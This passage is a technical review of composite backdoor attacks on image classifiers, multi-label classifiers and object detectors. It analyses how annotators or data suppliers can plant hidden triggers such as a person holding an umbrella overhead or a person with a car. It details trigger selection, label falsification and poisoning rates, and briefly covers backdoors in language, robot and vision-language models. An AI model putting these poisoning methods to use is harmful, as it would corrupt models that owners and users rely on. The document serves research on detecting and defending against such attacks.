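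Lin and colleagues trained the verification network on the YouTube faces and tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which contains different people. The network judged 88.6% of clean pairs correctly, and the backdoor worked on 80.1% of the images with the trigger. The paper reports no accuracy for a verification network without a backdoor, so readers cannot tell how the backdoor affected accuracy. The results do show that the attack does not depend on a final layer with one output per person.

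The embeddings of A and B also moved unexpectedly far apart, to a distance of more than 12 on the network's own scale. Lin and colleagues suggest that this separation supports the backdoor. A possible reason is that if A and B were close together, a picture of both would lie near them and be harder to move to C without moving A and B too.

### A failed attempt without training data

Lin and colleagues first tried a version of the attack for an attacker who has the finished model but none of its training images. Earlier researchers had done this with patch triggers by searching for inputs that make the model produce a high score for a chosen label, then retraining the model on these substitute images.

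Lin and colleagues tried two variants of the composite trigger on CIFAR-10. In one, they generated an "airplane" and a "car" separately and joined them with the mixer. In the other, they searched for a single image that scored high for both labels. Both performed poorly on images with the trigger and lowered accuracy on clean images.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety. The search tends to find the same few combinations of features, but the backdoor has to respond to any airplane with any car. This does little harm to a patch trigger, because a patch always looks the same. The failure suggests that an attacker needs varied real pictures of each component. Such pictures of well-known people or common objects are easy to find outside the owner's dataset, although Lin and colleagues did not test an attack that used them.

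### Replications and newer networks

There is little independent evidence for the classification results. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), which presents a method for detecting backdoors, ran Lin and colleagues' published code on CIFAR-10 with the same three classes. It reports the detector's performance but not the attacked model's ASR or clean accuracy. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the code plants a backdoor, but it doesn't show how reliable that backdoor is.

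Ma and colleagues built their own version of Lin and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits, in which the model labels half of a 0 joined to half of a 1 as "2". Its ASR was 95.4%, higher than in any of Lin and colleagues' classifiers, but its clean accuracy was only 86.1%, compared with 99.1% for the attack Ma and colleagues designed themselves. This 13-point gap is far larger than the losses Lin and colleagues report, and a customer who tested the model on ordinary digits would probably have rejected it. Ma and colleagues wanted a comparison for their own attack and had little reason to tune the older one, so the method may be able to do better. It may also be poorly suited to digits, because half of one digit often looks like half of another. Even so, the method evidently does not always keep the loss of accuracy as small as it was in the original experiments.

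As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication on a vision transformer or another recent architecture. Recent work on backdoors in such models mostly concerns other triggers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) divides common triggers into patches, fixed patterns blended into the image, and patterns that change with the image, but does not list combinations of objects. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a defence against ten attacks and includes vision transformers, but the composite attack is not one of the ten.

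Two studies come closer. Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C^2 ATTACK*, planted backdoors in classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Their trigger is a familiar concept such as water. They gave a false label to the 1% of training images in which the concept was strongest, so a picture of a duck on water might be labeled "boat". They report high attack success rates, which suggests that familiar content can serve as a trigger in newer models. But a single concept sets off the backdoor, so the trigger is not composite.

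*DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on vision transformers whose trigger has several parts and follows a logical rule. The attack writes the backdoor directly into the weights and needs no training data, a setting in which Lin and colleagues failed. The paper reports success rates near 100% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A vision transformer can therefore probably carry out a rule with several conditions, but the paper doesn't test whether it would learn such a rule from joined pictures of known classes.

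There is reason to expect the attack to work on a vision transformer, which also extracts features of several classes before its last layer picks one label. But developers often train these models with an augmentation that pastes part of one picture into another and divides the label between the two classes by area. An image of half an airplane beside half a car is then labelled half "airplane" and half "car", which contradicts a poisoned image labelled "bird". The augmented images would also make the edge between the two parts a weaker clue, as mixed samples do. An attacker could switch the augmentation off, but only if they control training rather than just supply part of the data.

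## Category combinations as triggers in multi-label classifiers

Photographs of everyday scenes often show several of the categories that a multi-label classifier reports. The training set therefore already contains images with suitable combinations, and an attacker doesn't need a mixer to create them. In a 2023 attack by Chen and colleagues, a labelling contractor picks a set of categories as the trigger, finds every training image that contains the whole set, and falsifies the annotations of those images. The owner then trains the model as usual on the unedited photographs and falsified annotations.

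A category combination is a co-occurrence trigger, and correlations between labels help it work. Chen and colleagues give the example of a street crossing, where recognising a traffic light and a pedestrian makes a model more likely to report a car but raises the chance of it reporting a handbag much less. Models learn such correlations from the annotations because doing so improves accuracy, and the false annotations add one more to learn.

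The experiments used COCO, with 80 categories and about 122,000 images, and the 2007 and 2012 editions of Pascal VOC, with 20 categories and about 10,000 images each. Chen and colleagues attacked ML-GCN, which uses a graph of how the labels relate to one another, and ML-Decoder, which uses attention to find the features of each label. Attention gives some parts of the image more weight than others.

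### Three effects on the output

The main COCO trigger is {person, car, traffic light}. On a street scene with all three, the attack can have these effects:

| Effect | Change to the training annotations | Output of the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | person, car, traffic light |
| An object disappears | remove "traffic light" | person, car |
| An object appears | add "truck" | person, car, traffic light, truck |
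| An object is renamed | remove "traffic light", add "truck" | person, car, truck |

A multi-label classifier outputs labels without locations, so renaming an object means removing one label and adding another at the same time. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a car that becomes a truck, which looks like an ordinary confusion. In their experiment, however, the attack removes the label "traffic light" and adds "truck", two objects nobody would confuse.

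They choose the target label so that a person checking the annotations is unlikely to notice anything. For a disappearance, they remove the component least related to the rest of the trigger. For an appearance, they add the outside category most related to it, such as a truck in a street. They measure relatedness by the conditional probability $P(A \mid B)$, where $A$ is the presence of the candidate category and $B$ the presence of the trigger. Taken literally, this gives 1 for every component, because a component is always present when the trigger is. The measure makes sense if $B$ means the other components. For {person, car}, the comparison is then

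$$
P(\text{car} \mid \text{person}) = \frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{person}}}, \qquad P(\text{person} \mid \text{car}) = \frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{car}}}
$$

where $N$ counts images. The numerators are equal, so with two components the rule always removes the less common one. In VOC that is the car.

Adding a closely related category has a drawback for the attacker. Some of the street scenes already show a truck, so their annotations don't change and they don't teach the model anything false. An untampered model is also more likely to report a truck in a street scene by mistake, which makes a control more important.

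The evidence is much stronger for disappearances than for the other two effects. For each of those two, Chen and colleagues trained one ML-Decoder model on COCO with 1.4% of the annotations falsified. They plotted the attack success rate during training and described it as satisfactory. They compared datasets and architectures only for disappearances.

### How often the combination occurs

Unlike an attacker who can add images to the training set, a malicious annotator can only use the images already in it. Chen and colleagues falsify the labels of every image that contains the trigger, so the poisoning rate is the share of images that contain it. That share is about 1.5% in the COCO training set for a person, a car and a traffic light, and about 5% in VOC for a person and a car.

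The natural frequency of a combination is an upper limit on the poisoning rate. The annotator could falsify the labels of only some images that contain the combination, but the attack would be weaker because the model would see fewer poisoned examples and the remaining images would show it the same combination with correct labels.

This rules out most combinations. The 80 categories of COCO have $2^{80}$ subsets (about $10^{24}$), but almost none occur in a photograph. Chen and colleagues discard combinations that are too long, too rare or too common, and choose from the rest by how much harm an error would cause.

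To see how much frequency matters, they trained ML-Decoder on five triggers of equal length that occur in different numbers of images. The ASR rose smoothly with frequency while mean average precision (mAP) stayed about the same, and they concluded that a frequency of 1.5% is enough for an effective attack. But each trigger used a different set of categories, so part of the rise may come from the model recognising some objects more reliably than others.

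A common trigger also occurs in ordinary use. If one VOC photograph in twenty contains a person and a car, about one in twenty of a user's photographs from similar sources will too, and the model will fail to report the car in most of them. A patch backdoor causes no such errors until someone adds the patch. A rarer combination would cause fewer errors but give the attacker fewer images to falsify.

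Xu and colleagues make a similar argument about all label-only attacks. In the version published in 2026, they claim that the loss of clean accuracy is directly proportional to the poisoning rate. In the extended version, they claim only that higher rates tend to go with larger losses and that the size of the loss depends on the rule the model has learned. The weaker claim is more plausible here because a model that learns the rule badly makes fewer of the planted errors, and averaging over many categories can reduce the effect of those it makes.

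Falsifying the labels of every image that contains the trigger also leaves a trace in the annotations. After the attack on VOC, no training image is labelled with both "person" and "car", although one in twenty should be. Chen and colleagues argue that false labels pass for carelessness, citing an estimate that 30% of a Google dataset of emotions is mislabelled. That is a fair point about any single photograph, but carelessness would not remove a common pair completely. An owner who counted the pairs would notice that this one was missing, unless the contractor had labelled only part of the data. For the COCO trigger, the owner would have to count groups of three.

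### Longer combinations

Chen and colleagues also compared COCO triggers of two, three, four, five and six categories. They used 280 images for each, about 0.35% of the training set, so that the number of false annotations could not explain any difference. The attack success rate fell as the number of categories rose.

Their explanation is that a longer combination has more subsets, and images of those subsets keep their correct labels. If the backdoor removes "traffic light" when a person and a car are also present, photographs of a traffic light alone, with only a person, or with only a car all teach the model to report the light. A trigger of $n$ categories has $2^{n-1}-1$ incomplete combinations that include the target, which is 1 for two categories, 3 for three and 31 for six. The same photographs should also help prevent the backdoor from firing falsely.

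A simple score, again with invented numbers, shows why these cases leave the model less room. Let $t$ be the strength of the target's own features and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the strengths of the other $k = n-1$ components, each between 0 and 1. The model reports the target if

$$
s = 10t - \frac{10}{k}\,(x_1 + \dots + x_k) - \frac{5}{k} > 0
$$

When all components are clearly visible, $s$ is $-5/k$, so the target disappears. If one of the other components is missing, $s$ is $+5/k$ and the target stays. The distance from the threshold is 5 for a pair, 2.5 for three categories and 1 for six. No other choice of weights gives a larger distance while the weight of $t$ stays at 10.

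If the target is clear but the other objects are small or partly hidden, with strengths of 0.8, the score becomes $2 - 5/k$, which is $-3$ for a pair, $-0.5$ for three categories and $+1$ for six. The two shorter triggers still work, but the longest one fails.

This score is a plain weighted sum. The earlier single-label example needed an extra thresholding step to predict C only when A and B were both present. In a multi-label classifier, each label already has its own threshold, so the last layer alone could apply the rule if the features it receives are good enough.

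Lin and colleagues saw almost no decline when they went from two trigger people to four. Their training data supports the explanation, because it had few or no correctly labeled photographs of incomplete groups. Training a network on single portraits and complete groups gives it no examples that contradict a loose version of the rule.

Trigger length probably matters, but the COCO comparison doesn't isolate its effect. It used one trigger for each length, so the categories changed along with their number. Scenes with six kinds of object also tend to be crowded, and a model that misses one of the objects can't react to the full combination.

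### Success rates beside ordinary errors

A clean model also misses some cars and traffic lights, so the table gives its error rate beside the ASR. Chen and colleagues measured the ASR only on trigger images that the clean model had classified correctly.

| Dataset | Architecture | Errors of the clean model | ASR of the backdoored model | Highest ASR during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | ML-Decoder | 9.4% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
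| VOC 2007 | ML-GCN | 23.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-Decoder | 10.4% | 85.5% | 91.9% |
| VOC 2012 | ML-GCN | 27.8% | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| COCO | ML-Decoder | 9.6% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| COCO | ML-GCN | 36.6% | 96.1% | 98.2% |

The two middle columns give percentages of different sets of images, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful. If $e$ is the clean model's error rate and $a$ is the ASR on the remaining images, the share of all images with the trigger on which the backdoor turned a right answer into a wrong one is $(1-e)\,a$. For COCO, this is $0.904 \times 0.891$, or about 81%, with ML-Decoder and $0.634 \times 0.961$, or about 61%, with ML-GCN. ML-GCN has the higher ASR, at 96.1%, but that figure excludes more than a third of the images because the clean model had already failed on them.

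The filter doesn't remove ordinary errors completely. Two clean models from separate training runs make somewhat different mistakes, so a second clean model would fail on some of the images that the first got right. ML-GCN misses many traffic lights on COCO even without a backdoor, so these errors could account for several points of its ASR there. Testing a second clean model on the filtered images would have measured this effect.

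Chen and colleagues conclude that ML-GCN is the more vulnerable architecture. They suggest that its label graph makes a scene with a person and a car but no traffic light seem plausible, since such scenes are more common than those with all three. The filtered figures support the conclusion on VOC 2007 and COCO but not on VOC 2012, where ML-Decoder is half a point higher. A simpler explanation is that ML-GCN's scores for these objects probably lie closer to the threshold, because it recognises them less reliably to begin with, so a smaller drop takes them below it.

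The 98% attack success rate (ASR) in the abstract comes from the last column, which records the highest value reached at any point in training. A model's owner would have no reason to stop training there. Owners usually keep the version with the best mean average precision (mAP), and for those versions the ASR was between 85.0% and 96.1%. Stopping early wouldn't have protected them. For ML-Decoder on COCO, the ASR levelled off in the same pass through the data as normal performance.

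### When the target is one of the components

In the VOC attack, the trigger is {person, car} and the backdoor removes "car". The resulting behaviour is simpler than the name of the trigger suggests:

| Person present | Car present | Correct output | Backdoored output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | person | person |
| no | yes | car | car |
| yes | yes | person, car | person |

The model should report a car only when $\text{car} \land \lnot\,\text{person}$ holds, so it suppresses cars whenever a person is present. The rule needs both objects only because a model cannot suppress a car that isn't in the picture. This makes the backdoor hard to tell from a source-specific one, in which the person is a single-object trigger and images with cars are the source class.

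The trigger is still composite, but a high ASR on VOC does not show that the model has learned to combine two signals into a new one. Testing on images of people alone does not help either, because "car" is missing from the correct answer anyway, so the useful test is an image of a car with nobody near it.

The COCO trigger is a better example of a combination. The condition for reporting a traffic light is $\text{light} \land \lnot(\text{person} \land \text{car})$, so the model has to react to a person and a car together but not to either one alone. In general, when a backdoor makes one of the trigger's $n$ categories disappear from the output, the other $n-1$ act as the signal. When it adds a category outside the trigger, such as "truck", all $n$ do.

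A test on text has a more extreme version of the problem. Chen and colleagues attacked a classifier of Reuters news stories with a trigger of three topic codes, M141 (soft commodities), M14 (commodity markets) and MCAT (markets in general). The backdoor removed MCAT, and the ASR was 91.6% with 5% of the labels falsified. These codes are nested, so any story with M141 also has the other two, and the trigger amounts to M141 alone. The same could happen with images if a dataset had nested labels such as "animal", "dog" and "poodle".

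### A combination that does not occur naturally

Chen and colleagues also tried a car and a television, a pair that hardly ever occurs in photographs. For this they had to let the attacker add edited images rather than only change labels. From VOC 2012 they took 231 photographs whose only category was a car and 83 whose only category was a television. They pasted televisions into the top left corner of the car photographs, each at a ninth of the size of the background, and labelled the results only "television". An ML-Decoder model trained on these images and the normal data failed to report the car in 91.8% of the test images. The poisoning rate was 4%, which suggests that they used each car photograph about once.

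The result shows that an attacker who can supply images doesn't need a common combination. A rare pair also causes fewer accidental errors in ordinary use, although a person is more likely to notice one, such as a television next to a car.

What the model learned is less clear. Every falsified image had a pasted rectangle of the same relative size in the same corner, and the test images were made the same way. A model could reach 91.8% by dropping "car" whenever it detects such a rectangle. The mixer experiments of Lin and colleagues show how easily a network learns this kind of shortcut, since without mixed samples theirs reacted to the edge between two halves of an image. Testing with a chair pasted into the corner, or with a real photograph of a television in a car park, would have shown whether the model responded to the combination of television and car or to the pasted rectangle. Chen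 and colleagues describe the test as a quick experiment, but they also conclude from it that an attacker can use any trigger, which is too general a conclusion to draw from one pair pasted in one way.

As in the main VOC attack, the target is one of the two components. If the model did learn to recognise the television, it learned to suppress cars when a single object is present.

### Losses on clean test images

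Chen and colleagues report that the backdoored models perform about as well as clean ones, and conclude that an owner would find it hard to notice the attack by checking performance. Each pair of figures below gives the clean model's result first. Overall precision and recall count all labels in the test set together, so common categories affect them more than rare ones do.

| Dataset | Architecture | mAP | Overall precision | Overall recall |
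|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | ML-Decoder | 95.2 / 93.7 | 91.8 / 93.1 | 92.4 / 87.8 |
| VOC 2007 | ML-GCN | 90.8 / 89.9 | 88.3 / 89.0 | 83.2 / 80.7 |
| VOC 2012 | ML-Decoder | 95.0 / 93.5 | 89.5 / 87.7 | 92.7 / 90.1 |
| VOC 2012 | ML-GCN | 90.1 / 89.2 | 84.2 / 84.9 | 86.3 / 85.0 |
| COCO | ML-Decoder | 90.0 / 89.5 | 85.5 / 85.3 | 83.6 / 84.4 |
| COCO | ML-GCN | 82.6 / 82.3 | 85.5 / 84.0 | 73.9 / 74.1 |

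Recall fell in all four VOC comparisons, by as much as 4.6 points, and rose slightly in both COCO comparisons. One possible reason for the drops is that the test sets still contained images with the trigger. Chen and colleagues call the test images benign but don't say whether they removed those that show the whole combination.

A rough calculation makes this explanation plausible. Suppose that VOC images have 1.5 labels on average and that 5% of the test images contain both a person and a car. Every 100 images then include 150 labels and five images with the trigger. The backdoor in ML-Decoder removes "car" from about 80% of those five images, so it removes 4 labels, or 2.7 points of recall. That is more than half of the fall on VOC 2007. On COCO, with about three labels per image and the trigger in 1.5% of images, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.4 points, which chance differences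 between training runs could easily hide.

If Chen and colleagues removed the images containing the trigger, the fall in recall is more worrying for the attacker, because the model would be missing objects in photographs that should not activate the backdoor. Results for each category, with and without the trigger images, would show whether this is happening.

The small changes in mAP are weak evidence about the category under attack, because mAP is an average over all categories. A fall of 1.5 points over 20 categories adds up to 30 points, all of which could be in "car". On COCO, the fall of 0.5 points over 80 categories adds up to 40.

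### Later tests of the attack

Xu and colleagues have since repeated the attack on VOC with the original code. They tried every label combination that made up between 4% and 6% of the training images, and compared the results with those of their own generative method.

| Measure | Chen and colleagues' attack, VOC 2007 | Xu and colleagues' attack, VOC 2007 | Chen and colleagues' attack, VOC 2012 | Xu and colleagues' attack, VOC 2012 |
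|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 87.5 ± 14.2 | 67.5 ± 7.2 | 85.2 ± 13.0 | 70.1 ± 8.5 |
| mAP | 91.8 ± 1.1 | 93.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 93.7 ± 0.4 |
| Average precision, attacked category | 74.8 ± 3.1 | 93.5 ± 0.3 | 72.6 ± 4.9 | 93.4 ± 0.3 |

The average ASR of the older attack is close to the figure Chen and colleagues reported for ML-Decoder, so {person, car} was not an unusually favourable choice. The large standard deviation means some combinations work much worse, and Xu and colleagues describe the attack as highly sensitive to the class it targets. An annotator limited to the combinations in one dataset may therefore have no good option. The comparison with the original results is only approximate, because Xu and colleagues treat the attack as changing a source class into a target class, while the original tables cover disappearances.

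Average precision for the attacked category was about 19 points lower than with the newer method on VOC 2007 and 21 points lower on VOC 2012. The damage also seems to extend beyond that category, because a 19-point loss in one of 20 categories would lower mAP by just under 1 point, and the mAP gap on VOC 2007 was 2.1 points.

Xu and colleagues therefore judge the attack effective but too conspicuous. In their summary, it fails three of six criteria: a clean accuracy loss of at most 1%, a poisoning rate of at most 1%, and the ability to work on different kinds of task. They credit it with an ASR of at least 90%, which is generous given their own averages. Their method avoids nearly all of the accuracy loss, but in this setting it has a clearly lower ASR and needs a generated image each time. The older attack needs only a suitable street scene.

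Chen and colleagues expect the attack to carry over to object detection and segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, but outside image classification they tested it only on news stories. Label-only attacks on single-label models, such as the one by Jha and colleagues, use other kinds of trigger. In *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024) present a defence specifically for the multi-label attack, based on resetting part of a suspicious model's weights and retraining it.

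## Spatial relations between objects as triggers in object detectors

Lin and colleagues attacked object detectors with category combinations three years before Chen and colleagues suggested doing so. Most of Lin and colleagues' triggers also depend on how the two objects are arranged, as with the umbrella held overhead.

Object detectors suit spatial triggers because their training data records the position and size of each labelled object. A COCO photograph contains 7.7 labelled objects on average, each with a bounding box. An attacker can find every photograph with a suitable arrangement by comparing box coordinates, without editing any of them. The labels used to train a multi-label classifier record only which objects are present, for example that a person and an umbrella are somewhere in the picture.

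### A rule about two boxes

Lin and colleagues describe an arrangement partly by the overlap ratio that also serves to check whether a detector has put a box in the right place. It is called intersection over union (IoU), and here it compares the boxes of two different objects. For a person's box $P$ and an umbrella's box $U$, it is

$$
\text{IoU}(P, U) = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap U)}{\text{area}(P \cup U)}
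$$

The result is 0 for boxes that don't overlap and 1 for identical boxes.

The rule for "a person holding an umbrella overhead" has four conditions:

1. The centre of $U$ is higher than the top edge of $P$.
2. The centre of $P$ lies between the left and right edges of $U$.
3. $\text{IoU}(P, U)$ is greater than 0.07.
4. The area of $P$ is between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of $U$.

The last condition makes it likely that the person and the umbrella are at similar distances from the camera. Suppose the person's box is 60 units wide and 170 tall, with its left edge at 40 and its bottom edge at 0, and the umbrella's box is 120 wide and 70 tall. The area ratio is then about 1.2, which meets the fourth condition wherever the umbrella is.

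| Umbrella | Left and right edges | Bottom and top edges | IoU | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 10, 130 | 145, 215 | 0.09 | all four |
| In front of the chest | 10, 130 | 80, 150 | 0.29 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| At the person's side | 90, 210 | 60, 130 | 0.04 | 4 only |

The umbrella in front of the chest overlaps the person most, so overlap alone would be a poor test. Even the full rule doesn't determine who is holding the umbrella, since a person standing under a friend's umbrella can meet all four conditions.

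The attacker uses the rule only to select images. The detector has to learn the arrangement from those images, and it may learn a looser or stricter condition than the rule.

### Seven triggers and their scores

Lin and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a detector that predicts boxes and labels in a single pass, unlike Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions first. They tested seven triggers on COCO, Pascal VOC and the detection images from the ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC). All the scores below, including those for the backdoor, are mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 1.

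| Dataset | Trigger | False detection | Clean images, without / with backdoor | Trigger images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | person holding an umbrella overhead | traffic light | 0.568 / 0.566 | 0.769 |
| COCO | person walking a dog | stop sign | 0.568 / 0.567 | 0.750 |
| COCO | cake and knife | bowl | 0.568 / 0.569 | 0.645 |
| VOC | person walking a dog | motorbike | 0.737 / 0.736 | 0.654 |
| VOC | chair and dining table | bicycle | 0.737 / 0.731 | 0.697 |
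| ILSVRC | person with a tie | hot dog | 0.646 / 0.640 | 0.551 |
| ILSVRC | keyboard and mouse | toaster | 0.646 / 0.624 | 0.521 |

Some of the rules are much looser than the one for the umbrella. A cake and a knife only have to overlap slightly, and a keyboard and a mouse only have to be close together.

Average precision on trigger images can differ greatly from the share of images on which the backdoor works. Suppose a detector puts the false traffic light in the right place in 80 of 100 trigger images and reports no other traffic lights. Its average precision for that label is about 0.80. If it also reported one misplaced traffic light for every correct one, with similar confidence, its average precision would drop to about 0.40, although the backdoor would still work on 80 images. Average precision also counts detections with very low confidence, which an ordinary user would never see.

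Lin and colleagues do not state whether the mean covers only the target label or every object in the trigger images. Only the target label seems more likely, because they describe the clean models' scores on these images as very low, even though a clean model would still detect the people and umbrellas.

They attribute the low ILSVRC scores to poor annotations. The ILSVRC detectors also had the smallest share of poisoned images, 0.2%, compared with 0.7% on COCO and 1.1% on VOC. The share can't be the whole explanation, though, since scores were mostly higher on COCO than on VOC.

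The loss on clean images was largest for the keyboard and mouse, at 0.022. Across the 60 ILSVRC categories that Lin and colleagues used, this adds up to a loss of 1.3 in average precision. A single category can lose at most 1, so the damage can't be limited to "toaster", although some of it may be chance variation between training runs.

### Natural and pasted training images

To compare two sources of poisoned images for the umbrella trigger, Lin and colleagues trained one detector on COCO photographs that already contained the arrangement and another on images that a mixer had pasted together. On unedited photographs, the detector trained on natural images scored 0.769 and the one trained on pasted images scored 0.727. Their mAP on clean images was almost the same.

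Natural images also save the attacker work because they have no pasted edges, so the training set doesn't need mixed samples. The score advantage is less certain because it is based on one detector of each kind and 290 test images.

The 0.727 is also informative because, unlike the CIFAR-10 classifiers, this detector trained on pasted images but reacted to photographs without pasted edges. It must therefore have learned something about people and umbrellas.

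Lin and colleagues also took "a few" photographs of a person holding an umbrella, and report that these triggered the backdoor. The photographs suggest that the backdoor also works on images outside COCO, but they don't establish a success rate because the paper gives no count or record of failures.

### Umbrellas that are not overhead

Lin and colleagues' paper has even weaker evidence that the detector needs the right arrangement. Its only evidence is the photograph in which nobody holds the umbrella overhead, which shows the intended behaviour but not how often the detector gets such cases wrong.

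Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) measured it for a similar backdoor in *CIS-BA*. They attacked YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv8 by changing only the labels in COCO. Their rule requires the top of the person's box to lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box to lie within the umbrella's width. About 1.5% of the training photographs contain such a pair. One version of the attack relabels the person as a stop sign, and another deletes the person's annotation so that the detector learns to miss the person.

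They tested the detectors on nine videos with 17,100 frames in total. Unlike Lin and colleagues' scores, these figures are percentages of frames on which the planted error occurred:

| Detector and planted error | Overhead, varied light, distance and angle | Overhead, varied umbrella position | Outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, stop sign | 99.7% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| YOLOv3, person missed | 99.7% | 95.4% | 0.5% |
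| YOLOv8, stop sign | 99.2% | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8, person missed | 98.8% | 95.9% | 1.6% |

The last column covers 3,199 frames from three videos in which the person and umbrella did not satisfy the rule. The low rates make sense because COCO also contains correctly labelled people with umbrellas in other positions, which serve as counterexamples.

In one video, YOLOv8 did much worse than the averages, reporting a stop sign in 11.0% of the frames outside the rule. Zhao and colleagues found that the false alarms and failed attacks in this video occurred when the boxes were very close to the limits of the rule. Two frames on either side of a limit can look almost identical, and a detector trained on examples is unlikely to learn exactly where the limit is. The error rate therefore depends on how many borderline positions a test includes.

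The number of frames also overstates the evidence, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical at 60 frames per second and the three videos with varied umbrella positions involve only two people and two umbrellas. Zhao and colleagues give no error rate for a clean detector on the same frames, which matters most for the version in which the person goes undetected.

They conclude that a user could hardly discover the backdoor by checking performance, because mAP fell by at most 0.9 points out of 100. But much of the loss could be in one category, "stop sign", as in the multi-label attacks, since about 75 of COCO's 5,000 validation images should contain the trigger if it is as common there as in the training set.

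### A T-shirt and a mug

Other researchers have backdoored detectors with a single everyday object. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) describe an attack in which a person wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear disappears from the detector's output. They added about 500 video frames to the VOC training set and drew a box around everyone except the wearer of that shirt. People in black or yellow shirts with the same bear kept their boxes.

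They recorded 19 test videos with about 11,800 frames and criticise Lin and colleagues for not running a comparable test in the physical world. On the main set of videos, the average attack success rate was 97.9% for YOLOv3 and 99.0% for CenterNet, another one-pass detector.

The shirt resembles a composite trigger because both the blue colour and the bear have to be visible. The detectors still found people wearing the same shirt in other colours. They also found everyone in a video of people walking away from the camera, where the bear was out of sight. However, neither "blue" nor "bear logo" is a category the detector reports, so the trigger isn't composite in the sense used here.

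The arrangement of a person and an umbrella changes less as the person turns. In a video of the person turning in a full circle, Zhao and colleagues' backdoors worked on at least 95.7% of frames. But anyone can activate an umbrella trigger by accident on a rainy day, while the shirt trigger requires a particular shirt.

The T-shirt experiments also suggest a limit on attacks that make people disappear. Changing the annotations alone gave an average ASR of 14.3% against Faster R-CNN. Ma and colleagues explain that this detector trains on a random sample of background regions, so it rarely learns from the person without a box. When they also changed the training procedure, the ASR rose to 94.0%. An annotator can't change the training procedure. Zhao and colleagues tested their label-only attack only on YOLO detectors.

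In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used a mug as a trigger that was meant to work anywhere in the image. They photographed the mug from many angles and pasted it into training images at different sizes and positions. The detector was DETR, which uses a transformer to relate every part of the image to every other part.

In one experiment, the attack used the mug to try to make the detector label every object as a person. The ASR was 84.7% with the mug in the top left corner and 82.6% averaged over positions across the whole image. An ordinary patch trained in one corner scored 85.2% there but only 4.5% on average elsewhere. Liu and colleagues inserted the mug digitally in these tests, so the results don't show how well a real mug would work in front of a camera. They also poisoned at least 30% of the training images, many times the share in the umbrella attacks.

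### Objects outside the pair

The label a detector gives one box can depend on what is next to it. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, for example, an umbrella changes the label of the person beneath it. Lin and colleagues did not test their detectors on a third object because they assumed that each box is labelled independently, which is not true in general.

How far this influence reaches depends on the detector. YOLOv3 divides the image into coarser and finer grids and makes predictions for each cell. Zhao and colleagues plotted these predictions and found signs of the backdoor in a grid of 40 by 40 cells but not in one of 80 by 80. They attribute this to each cell in the finer grid drawing on too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella. In an image with three people, the detector relabelled only the one in the right position.

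DETR has no such narrow limit, and the mug in a corner of the picture changed the labels of objects elsewhere in it. A person under an umbrella might therefore change the label of a distant car in this kind of detector, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Robots and vision-language models

Outside object detectors, relations between two objects seem to have received little attention as triggers. The closest example is *FlowHijack* (2026), an attack on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its triggers include an inverted cup and an open drawer, which depend on an object's state and not just its presence, but each needs only one object. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) requires two conditions in a robot model, a particular starting pose and a faint image pattern, but neither is an ordinary object.

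*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes triggers for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Some of these triggers are in the image alone, and others pair an image patch with certain words in the prompt. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), the trigger is a mismatch between the image and the accompanying text, so the relation is between image and text rather than between two objects in a scene.

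## False firing when one component appears alone

A composite backdoor fires falsely when it gives the planted output although part of the trigger is missing. In Zhao and colleagues' umbrella videos, the missing part was the arrangement. More often it is a component. A trigger made of A and B can be incomplete in several ways, and each one needs its own rate:

- A alone
- B alone
- A or B with an unrelated object, K
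- two instances of A, or two of B
- A and B in the wrong relation, if the trigger requires a particular arrangement

If $S$ is a set of test images for one of these cases, the false-firing rate is

$$
F_S = \frac{\text{images in } S \text{ on which the model gives the target label}}{\text{all images in } S}
$$

The set must exclude images for which the target label is correct. For a backdoor that removes a label, the numerator is the number of images in which the object is visible but the model omits its label.

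An ordinary mistake can look like false firing, so the false firing rate needs to be compared with the error rate of a model without a backdoor. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in models that sort short messages by emotion. The trigger was the word "instantly" in the instruction together with "frankly" in the message, and the target label was "joy". On messages with incomplete triggers, a model without a backdoor wrongly answered "joy" 2.2% to 3.0% of the time. A backdoored model that does so 2% of the time may therefore be making only ordinary mistakes.

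If A and B happen to walk past a camera together and the model outputs C, this is not a false firing, because the backdoor has worked correctly even though nobody intended to use it. Which kind of accident is more common depends on the trigger. The full combination probably causes most accidental errors when the pair is as common as person and car in VOC, but false firings could easily outnumber them when the trigger is two particular people. For example, if A appears alone in 1,000 photographs for every one that also shows B, and the recogniser outputs C for 1% of the photographs of A alone, there will be ten false firings for each photograph of the pair.

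### Why clean accuracy can't measure it

A and B make up about 0.16% of a balanced test set for Lin and colleagues' face recogniser. If 64% of the photographs of A and B were classified as C, clean accuracy would fall by 0.64 × 0.16, or about 0.1 percentage points. Lin and colleagues report a rounded accuracy of 99.7% both with and without the backdoor, so the unrounded figures could differ by almost that much.

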